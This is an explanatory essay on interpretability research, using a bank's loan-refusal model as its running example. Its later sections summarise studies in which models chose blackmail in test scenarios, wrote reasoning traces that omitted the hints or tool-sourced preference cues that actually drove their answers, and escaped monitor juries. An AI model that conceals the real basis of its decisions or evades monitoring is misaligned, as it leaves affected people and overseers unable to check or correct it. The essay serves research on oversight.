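Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the exercise with single heads and ordinary text, across several model families. They compared each head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the change in that score when they ablated the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found repair in many later heads, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token scored higher without the head.

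Some of this repair involves no backup part, so repair alone doesn't show that another part has compensated for the loss. The rescaling before the output divides the final vector by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the model divides by less, and whatever the other parts contributed comes out larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to this rescaling.

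*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in unmodified models. The paper compares the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. If layers only built on one another, the values should be zero or above. In five of the seven model families studied, the average between adjacent layers was about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern appears during the main phase of training and is most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation, which are common in loan files.

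They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. They also showed, by intervening, that a layer corrects more strongly when the previous layer has written more strongly. So if the investigator weakens layer 14, layer 15 will correct less, and the answer will change less than he expected. A feature he reads from the stream just after layer 14 may also be largely gone one layer later.

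A weak effect from ablating one part is poor evidence that the part is unimportant, because other parts can compensate. A strong effect is better evidence that the part matters, if the replacement value was reasonable. McGrath and colleagues add that single ablations are still useful because the compensation is usually incomplete. They are less sure which part to count as the cause when a backup takes over, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help.

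### Tracing a path through the model

Patching tests parts that somebody already suspects. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to map the important steps behind a given token all at once. Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for them. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it reproduces the output that the MLPs compute from an activation instead of the activation itself. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The researchers call the model with these features in place of its MLPs the replacement model.

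The replacement is far from perfect. For a small 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which left out the ones the original found easy. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. An error term at each layer and token supplies whatever the features failed to reproduce, and they freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. On that prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model. The influence of one feature s on a later feature t is now a simple product:

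$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here aₛ is how active s is, and w is the combined strength of all the direct routes from s to t. Adding up these products gives the total input to t. The attribution graph is the network of all these influences, from the words of the prompt to the chosen token.

The error terms guarantee an exact match in output however bad the features are, so the match doesn't show that the features are good. An error term also has no incoming connections in the graph. If the loan model's handling of the missed payment falls partly into the error terms, the path back from "refuse" stops there.

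The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A setting that pruned less left 236 nodes and scored 0.87, but the larger graph is harder to read.

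When the method works, the result can be quite informative. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed some features working out the last digit while others estimated the rough size of the sum. To check this, researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest a last digit of 2, so the explanation is incomplete.

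For a loan decision, the graph's most serious omission is how the model directs its attention. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show that information about the missed payment reached the last token, but not why the model attended to that line of the file more than to the line about income. That might be most of what the applicant wants to know. The checking experiments also kept attention fixed, so they would not reveal what the graph left out.

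The graph may also be wrong about the parts it includes, since the replacement model can reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change to an activation in both the corrected replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

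According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the method, only about 25 per cent of prompts yield a satisfying insight. The nine case studies of Haiku in Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 companion paper presumably come from that successful quarter. The people who read the graphs also judge what counts as satisfying. They may be satisfied by a graph because it suggests a neat explanation, and showing that the explanation is true requires an intervention. More people can now try the method, since Anthropic has supported an open-source library for producing the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations.

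### From one token to a whole decision

An attribution graph explains only one of the refusal's two hundred tokens, and an agent may produce thousands. A graph for the obvious token, "refuse", will probably lead back to the trace, where the model has already written that her debts are too high. To find out why the model wrote that, the investigator needs more graphs, which will lead to still earlier words. If each graph captured 80 per cent of the influence and the losses compounded, a chain of five would capture about a third.

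Chance also plays a part. Suppose that after two sentences, the model gave a 55 per cent probability to "However" as the next word and 45 per cent to "The". The software drew "The", and the rest of the trace followed from that word. A circuit can explain why the model gave those probabilities, but not why the software drew "The".

For long traces, treating whole sentences as the parts is more practical. To measure the effect of sentence 5, the investigator cuts the trace just before it, lets the model continue from there a hundred times, and counts the refusals. He then does the same from just after sentence 5. If 50 of the first hundred runs end in "refuse" and 90 of the second hundred do, writing that sentence raised the chance of a refusal by 40 percentage points.

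In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on mathematics problems, with a hundred continuations per sentence. They compared runs that kept the sentence with runs in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning, because a paraphrase would hardly remove it. The sentences that most affected the final answer often set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Sentences that carried out a calculation tended to matter less, perhaps because the plan had already largely determined the calculation.

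Backup also occurs in reasoning traces. If the investigator deletes "she has missed a payment", the model may write it again two sentences later, so the deletion will seem to make no difference. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues resampled repeatedly to prevent similar content from reappearing later in the trace. Important planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects. In scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did.

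They also found that editing a trace by hand had smaller and less stable effects than choosing among continuations the model had produced. A sentence the model would never have written is a bit like an activation set to all zeros. Both put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach, so its response may tell us little about how it normally decides.

Resampling takes a lot of computation. A trace of 40 sentences would need about 4,000 continuations for one applicant. Resampling can also miss an influence that is spread across many sentences. Every continuation starts from the same application, so if the postcode makes each sentence slightly less favourable, no single sentence will stand out. The investigator would do better to change the postcode and run the model again from the start. When a sentence does stand out, the investigator learns that it mattered, but not how the later passes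 used it.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of neurons that produces a decision, such as the refusal, within a single pass. They worked with multi-layer perceptrons, which are used both as standalone networks and as parts of transformers. A set of neurons, or circuit, is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network for the application when all other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for one input. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

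Finding the circuit behind a decision is hard even in networks with few layers. Looking instead for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, or a small set to patch, is also hard. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, which is a problem for a bank that wants to know how its model will treat next year's applicants.

Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, for many of these problems, no fast method can guarantee even a close approximation to the smallest circuit, under several definitions of "close". But these results are about the worst case. They rule out a guarantee that covers every network, including networks built to be difficult, and they don't show whether a trained loan model is one of the difficult ones. In other fields, engineers routinely use solvers on large NP-complete problems, which works because the cases they meet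 are easier than the worst. Some circuit searches can be translated into those problems, so the same solvers might work here. Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it.

A quasi-minimal circuit meets a weaker requirement: it must be sufficient and contain at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient, but it may also include any number of superfluous neurons. Such circuits are easier to find. One can begin with the whole network and remove neurons one at a time, in any order. If the model refuses with all of its neurons and wouldn't with none, some removal must be the first to change the answer. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal.

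Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method, which tests components one by one and drops each whose removal makes little difference. In the loan model with a backup, if the method tested head A first, it would drop A because removing it changes nothing. B would then be indispensable, so the reported circuit would contain B. Testing B first would instead produce a circuit containing A. Either circuit is sufficient, but the investigator couldn't tell from the result that there was [another explanation of the same refusal](#).

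Newer methods reduce the computation needed for the search. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes inferring the connections from recorded activations instead of intervening on each part. The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of locations examined. The inferred connections are only statistical, so the investigator would have to confirm them by patching.

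If a researcher can narrow the search to ten heads, he can test all 1,023 combinations of them. Adolfi and colleagues prove that checks of this kind remain feasible even in a large network, as long as the list of candidates is short. But if he compiles that list by ablating one head at a time, he will miss A and B, because ablating either one alone doesn't reveal its role.

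## Whether a decision has one correct internal explanation

The investigator ends up with a circuit containing head A or one containing head B, depending on which head he tests first, and either circuit reproduces the refusal. Perhaps one of them is the right explanation and he lacks the evidence to tell which, or perhaps there is no right one.

Statisticians know a simpler version of this problem. Suppose a bank wants to estimate how much a missed payment (m) and a late fee (f) each add to an applicant's risk score:

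$$\text{risk} = \alpha m + \beta f$$

If everyone who missed a payment also paid a late fee, and nobody else did, then m and f are always equal and the data determine only the sum α + β. Setting α = 3 and β = 1 fits exactly as well as α = 1 and β = 3, and more applicants of the same kind wouldn't help. The parameters of a statistical model are identifiable if, given the model's assumptions, enough data would determine a single set of values. To identify α and β, the bank would need either a different kind of applicant, such as people who missed a payment but whose fee the lender waived, or a further assumption, such as that fees have no effect of their own.

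Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the idea of identifiability to explanations of neural networks. They take an explanation to be an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Once researchers have fixed what they want to explain and which tests an explanation must pass, the explanation is identifiable if only one candidate passes. Two explanations compete when they answer the same question but name different algorithms or different places. "The missed payment led to the refusal" and "head A carried the information to the last token" don't compete, because they answer different questions.

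### Two accounts of the same two neurons

A very small network is enough to produce a tie. Suppose the bank uses one to check for discrepancies. The form asks whether the applicant has other debts, and a credit report records whether she does. Let a be 1 if the form says yes and r be 1 if the report does, and 0 otherwise. The first layer copies the two answers, so h₁ = a and h₂ = r. The rest of the network computes

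$$y = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2) + \max(0,\, h_2 - h_1) = |h_1 - h_2|$$

and flags the application if y is above one half, which happens whenever the two documents disagree.

The investigator thinks the first layer stores the two answers separately, one in each neuron, and that the network compares them later. His colleague describes the same layer by the total s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. The colleague thinks the first layer already contains the comparison, and the later layers only check whether d is zero.

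They test their accounts by patching. Each replaces the value of one of his variables with the value it had for another application, and checks whether the output is what he predicted from his account. They start with an application where the answer is yes on both the form and the report, and take the replacement value from one where the answer is no on the form and yes on the report.

The investigator replaces h₁ with 0. The layer now holds (0, 1), so y is 1 and the network flags the application. He predicted this because a no on the form now conflicts with a yes in the report. The colleague changes d from 0 to −1 and keeps s at 2, which means setting h₁ to 0.5 and h₂ to 1.5. Again y is 1 and the network flags the application, as he predicted.

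The four possible applications can be paired in sixteen ways, and each account has two variables to swap, which makes 64 tests across the two accounts. Both accounts pass all their tests. When the investigator swaps one answer, the network flags the application exactly when the two answers now in the layer differ. When the colleague swaps d, the result follows the new d, and when he swaps s, nothing changes. Yet the accounts differ on whether the network has compared the documents by the end of the first layer, which matters to anyone who wants to know when a decision formed.

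### Matching an algorithm to a network

The general theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. The parts don't have to be neurons. Researchers usually apply an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, which re-describes the activation h in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable. To swap one variable, they compute

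$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with that variable's coordinates taken from } \varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

and let the network continue from h′. The share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy. The investigator's φ leaves the two neurons as they are, and his colleague's mixes them into s and d. Both score 100 per cent.

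### Counting the rivals

To see how common such ties are, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. It learned XOR, the same task as the discrepancy check, in which the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. Following this strategy, Méloux and colleagues listed every sub-network, ran each by itself, and kept the 85 that gave the right output on all the validation data. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

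Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then search the network for it. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms for XOR on every possible set of neurons and found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. Every one of these explanations scored perfectly on its test, with zero error for circuits, full consistency for gates or 100 per cent interchange accuracy.

Many of the competing explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one superfluous connection. In another of the networks, one can read the output neuron as "not P" or as "Q and not P", where P and Q are the neurons feeding it. These readings would differ only if P and Q were both off, which doesn't happen for any of the four inputs. But some of the disagreements are substantial. One neuron in the same network has a different activation level depending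 on whether zero, one or two inputs are 1. Depending on where we put the boundary between "off" and "on", the neuron detects either that the inputs aren't both 1 or that neither is.

The tests exclude most candidates. When Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 XOR formulas of limited depth on that network, only four fitted anywhere, but this still doesn't establish which one the network uses.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

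These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn a vast number of tasks, so it might have fewer competing explanations for each one. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That seems fair, but the number of competing explanations in a real loan model is still unknown.

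### When any algorithm fits any network

In the discrepancy check, the colleague's alignment map only added and subtracted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given some fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.

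These assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every application produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough map can identify the application from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then gets a perfect score because of what somebody built into it.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks the one that isn't the giver's. With a flexible enough map, this algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights on 100 per cent of swaps.

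One natural response is to restrict the map, and most researchers already allow only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps did much better on the trained model than on the untrained one, roughly in line with the model's own ability. But a linear map finds only what the model encodes linearly, and there is evidence that models encode some concepts in other ways. Researchers studying how a model encodes information therefore have to assume part of the answer in advance. The same trade-off arose with probes, where a more powerful probe finds more but may be computing the information itself instead of reading it from the model. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map should be and recommend deciding case by case.

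Another safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one that works on unfamiliar inputs.

Neither safeguard would settle the dispute about the discrepancy check. Both maps there are linear, and both work on every possible input.

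### From many explanations to none

One could use these results to argue that the refusal has no correct internal explanation:

1. Several incompatible explanations of the refusal pass every test.
2. Nothing else gives us grounds to choose one of them.
3. If nothing gives us grounds to choose, then none of them is the reason for the refusal.
4. So no internal explanation is the reason for the refusal.

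The evidence for the first premise is strong for tiny networks and indirect for large ones. Anyone with a better test or another basis for choosing could challenge the second premise.

The third concludes that no single explanation is correct because we can't find out which one is. That would be a mistake about a ship that sank without survivors, because it sank in one particular way even if two accounts fit all the wreckage. But nothing about a network is lost. The investigator and his colleague know every weight and activation in the discrepancy check and still disagree, so anyone who says that one of them is right has to say what further fact makes him right.

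However, this argument doesn't fully establish its conclusion. The difference h₁ − h₂ is as real as h₁, so one could equally conclude that both accounts correctly describe the same arithmetic, and that the mistake was to expect only one. Rival explanations can also agree on a lot. Both men accept that the network flags an application because the documents disagree. Similarly, the circuit containing head A and the one containing head B both pass on information about the missed payment. The applicant can therefore learn that the missed payment led to the refusal even if the engineer can't say which head was responsible.

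### Other grounds for choosing

A stricter test that allows only naturally occurring activations might break the tie. It would favor the investigator, whose swaps created only combinations that occur naturally, over the colleague, who had to set the neurons to 0.5 and 1.5, values that no application produces. But in a large model, almost any swap creates a combination of activations that the model has never produced, so this test would disqualify most of the experiments researchers now rely on.

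Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. This would rule out many of the circuits that merely reproduce the output. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do, because an explanation that passes many different tests deserves more trust. They don't claim that these measures would always leave only one explanation.

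Choosing the simplest explanation would rule out circuits with superfluous parts, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. In the discrepancy check, both accounts have two variables. The first layer is simpler in the investigator's account, where it only copies, and the later layers are simpler in his colleague's, where they only check for zero.

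Someone who wants to predict or control the model may not need to choose one explanation. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping values along a chosen direction can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so give a false picture of how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found this way still let researchers predict and change the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute resolves once each side states what it wants to use an explanation for.

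This works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. The two accounts of the discrepancy check always do, but two circuits that give the same results on this year's applications might differ on next year's. The bank would then have a practical reason to find out which circuit is right.

### Whether networks contain their own explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations are more than stories we tell about a network. On their Explanatory View, a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call an idealised statement of this explanation the ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is then faithful to the extent that its intermediate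 steps match the model's activations at each layer, so getting the right output isn't enough.

If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, the third premise fails, because the refusal has a correct explanation whether or not we can recognise it. Their standard would also reject an account that gets the right answers by a different route from the model's. But it doesn't obviously favour either account of the discrepancy check. The colleague can recover both neurons exactly from s and d, so his account matches the activations as well as the investigator's does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would need a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

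They also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what that person already understands and wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee a model's behaviour needs more detail than someone who only wants to steer it. So one network could have several good explanations for human readers even if it had only one ur-explanation.

Another question is whether people could understand the ur-explanation at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulate a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form claims that humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Both forms are limited to intelligences whose knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

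Alien concepts, meaning concepts that a model relies on but nobody could translate into human terms, would count against the principle. A single important one, in a model of the right kind, would refute the strong form. Refuting the weak form would require showing that such concepts account for most of the model's important behaviour.

It isn't enough that nobody has understood a feature so far, since someone might find a better explanation later. Someone would have to show that the loan model's refusals depend on the concept and that no amount of help would let a person grasp it. It is hard to see how anyone could show the second part until somebody defines the complexity class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true. They think interpretability couldn't succeed if even the weak form were false, which gives researchers a reason to hope that the weak form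 is true but no reason to believe it.

How many correct explanations a decision has is also a separate question from whether people can understand them. A decision might have exactly one correct explanation that relies on concepts unfamiliar to people, or several that anyone could follow.

### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers who disagree about whether a decision has one correct explanation also disagree about what to work on. Barez and colleagues describe an ambitious programme, associated with Leo Gao, to reverse-engineer models completely. Its supporters argue that understanding only part of a model can't rule out hidden failures in the rest. They propose to start with fairly lenient measures, such as how well a description of a feature predicts its activations, and to adopt stricter ones as methods improve. The work takes a lot of resources, and Gao acknowledges that current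 tools are far from achieving the goal. Non-uniqueness is most troublesome for this programme, because a complete account of a network should include which algorithm it runs, or why that question has no answer.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue for understanding the whole system on more practical grounds. They object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers pick a separate method for each context. One such method identifies what change to an applicant's file would have got her the loan. This is useful to her, but it doesn't show the bank how the model will treat an unfamiliar kind of applicant. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by working out what its parts do and how they work together.

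One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't led anyone to expect this, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image didn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. This is a good argument for looking at mechanisms, but a weaker one for explaining the whole system, because the researchers needed to understand only some of CLIP's neurons.

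Under the pragmatic programme, which Neel Nanda and others set out in 2025, researchers seek only knowledge that helps make future models safe. They choose test problems that resemble the ones they expect to face, and will use any method that works, including methods that ignore the model's internals. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. The teams used different techniques, so the exercise also showed which ones worked. A team could find the goal without deciding between rival circuits.

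This is probably enough for most of what the bank needs. If changing the missed payment reliably changes the answer, the bank can tell the applicant so without deciding between heads A and B. It's harder to show that the postcode played no part in any refusal. Even after finding one route by which the missed payment affects the answer, the postcode could still affect it by another, and nobody can yet trace every route through a model of that size.

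## Whether the reasons a model states are the reasons it acted on

The bank's model explained the refusal in a short passage about debts before giving its answer. Anyone can read the passage in a minute without access to the weights, so the bank would like to copy it into the letter. The investigator objects because changing the missed payment changed the answer, but the passage doesn't mention that payment.

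The passage may still be true, since the debts may also have affected the decision, but it leaves out another factor that did. If the bank wants to rely on traces, it needs to know how often they leave out such factors and whether a reader would notice.

### Four claims about written reasoning

People who call a model transparent because it writes out its reasoning could mean several things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties, including reasoning visibility and mechanistic faithfulness. Reasoning visibility only requires that an observer can see some of the reasoning, whether or not it is accurate. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the written reasoning reflect the computation that produced the output. A single sentence meets this standard if the model's activations encode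 what the sentence states and that encoding contributes to the answer.

Mechanistic localizability means that researchers can find a compact part of the model, such as one direction in its activations, and predictably change the behaviour by intervening there. Behavioural monitorability means that a particular monitor, such as a person or another model, detects some property in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does. For example, if 53 per cent of a model's analyses are correct, a monitor that approves everything is right 53 per cent of the time, so a useful monitor must be right more often than that.

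The bank could have some of these without the others. A faithful trace might contain a bad argument about credit risk whose flaw the clerk can't spot. Or the clerk might catch every suspicious refusal by looking at the answers, even if the traces don't give the model's real reasons for them.

What anyone can establish also depends on the material they have. Li and colleagues list four tiers of access, starting closest to the computation:

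1. The internal computation, meaning the activations and the causal pathways through them.
2. The raw trace, exactly as the model wrote it.
3. A processed trace, such as the summary that a provider may release instead.
4. The explanation that users finally see, such as the bank's letter.

Each step down this list can lose or distort information. If the model wrote that it was unsure about the debts and then reversed its conclusion twice, a summary might present one confident argument. A bank that gets only summaries from its provider can't check for this. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Barez and others, which found that roughly a quarter of papers on written reasoning treated it as evidence that a model was interpretable, although a coherent trace by itself establishes only visibility.

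### A monitor that failed with the answer in front of it

Li and colleagues tested whether a monitor's failure is evidence against the trace. They gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 200 pieces of code and asked it to decide whether each contained a security vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. They then fed the model's own text back into it and trained probes on the resulting activations to detect whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data, or assessed exploitability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

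These scores are less impressive than they look, because the model was reading the text when it computed the activations. A simple classifier that only checked which words occurred in the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over such classifiers was also no greater on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a different model. For 170 of the 200 outputs, the text was actually the explanation that followed the trace, because the researchers' software had discarded everything before the marker that closes the trace.

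An intervention gave somewhat better evidence. The researchers replaced the part of the activation along the "identifies a vulnerability" direction with its average and had the model answer again. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same for each of five random directions. The model also stopped identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases where it had previously done so. This suggests the direction has some influence on the answer. But the result for verdicts narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in 23 of the 59 cases the software couldn't read both verdicts, so it is unknown whether those changed.

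The researchers then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge DeepSeek-14B's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases, while labelling everything "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. On analyses from two other models, it also did no better than labelling everything "correct". Across all three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

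In one case, the model claimed that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The danger doesn't exist, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the model's argument, but two human reviewers rejected it.

The jury's failure had little to do with faithfulness. An argument about null characters is wrong whether or not the model relied on it, and a second expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the first. So if the bank's monitor misses bad refusals, longer and more faithful traces may not help, and the bank may need a monitor that reads them better.

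The experiment leaves open whether some model could do this job, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that monitors get wrong. When it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, a jury of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models scored 71 per cent against the baseline's 53, although the Google model supplied usable votes on only 15 of the 59 cases.

### Planting a reason

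It is hard to check whether a reasoning trace omits the real reason for an answer when nobody knows that reason, so researchers plant one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favors a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they can check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023, as did Chen and colleagues in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. Both found that the trace often left out a hint that had changed the answer.

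Li and colleagues' second study used 398 questions, with hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor endorsed a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose the professor's answer on 112 of them. On 48 of these, it had answered correctly without the hint, so the hint probably caused the error. In one example, the model correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when told that the professor endorsed that answer. It didn't switch when a user suggested the same answer.

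A monitor given the trace and the correct answer identified whether the hint had changed the model's answer in all 22 cases of a balanced test. A rule that ignored the trace also got all 22 right, because the model gave the hinted answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every unchanged one.

The researchers also tried to find where in the model the hint took effect. In seven tests, they patched in activations from the run without the hint and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer came back. One scan over layers and word positions found promising places, but patching those places together didn't restore more of the preference in the changed cases than in the controls, nor did patching in a test on new cases. The hint's influence may be spread through the model, or the methods may have missed it.

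The model mentioned the professor in 73 per cent of the traces in a selected set. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a trace can mention a hint but misdescribe its role. The model might write that it considered the professor's view and then checked the question independently, when the professor's view determined its answer.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a trace should list the links the claim depends on and say whether anyone has tested each one. By this standard, their own study supports using the monitor to flag answers that a hint has changed, in cases like those tested. It doesn't support showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. The bank also couldn't send the applicant the passage about debts as the reason for her refusal without evidence that the passage reflects the computation and that the answer depended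 on it.

### Where the influence comes from

A loan agent is more likely to encounter an influence in something it looks up than a professor's hint in its instructions. Suppose it opens the branch's emails while checking a file, and several show that the manager prefers to avoid applicants from one district. Nobody has told the agent to act on this preference. If the preference affects its decision, will its trace show that?

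In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested cases like this on 15 open models. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and gave each model a cue about the user's preferences. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. Each form of the cue was worded identically in both places.

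They looked for more than a mention of the cue. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted those whose traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it, and called this share the verbalized commitment rate. They combined it with the share of all answers that followed the preference:

$$\text{unverbalized adoption} = \text{cue-following rate} \times (1 - \text{verbalized commitment rate})$$

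If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those have a trace that records the decision, then one answer in five (0.5 × 0.4) follows the preference without a record of the decision in its trace.

Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 models also adopted cues without saying so more often when the cues came from tool results. Raw material is harder to interpret, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between raw material and summaries. When Gema and colleagues compared summaries and raw material that models had rated about equally clear, the models still recorded the decision 13 to 14 percentage points more often for summaries.

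Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between user and tool on seven models and widened it on four. On the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because their traces revealed less about cues from the user. An auditor who measured only the gap would have recorded this as an improvement.

The traces also added little for a monitor that could already see the answers. When GPT-5.6-Luna read everything, it identified answers that had followed a preference with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.73. The trace added at most 0.02 to the AUC when the cue came from the user, and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. It helped a weaker monitor slightly in both cases.

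These results depend on another model's judgment of what counts as recording a decision. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main pattern. The rates also don't establish what caused any particular answer. The pattern is still a problem for the bank, because a loan agent gets most of its information from the places where traces least often recorded the decision.

### The argument from necessity

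There is a more hopeful argument about difficult tasks. A model may answer an easy question in its first pass and then write a justification for the answer it already has. On a hard one, it may have to work the answer out in the text:

1. The model cannot do the task without written reasoning.
2. So the decisive steps pass through the text.
3. So someone who reads the text can see those steps.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) attributed the failures in earlier hint experiments to tasks that didn't need written reasoning. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, called one of Emmons and colleagues' tests good news for monitoring, because two Gemini models could not hide their reasoning on hard science questions without becoming significantly less accurate.

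The first premise is about a particular model and task, so it may not hold for a better model. It is easy to test by making the model answer immediately, but the inferences that follow are harder to check.

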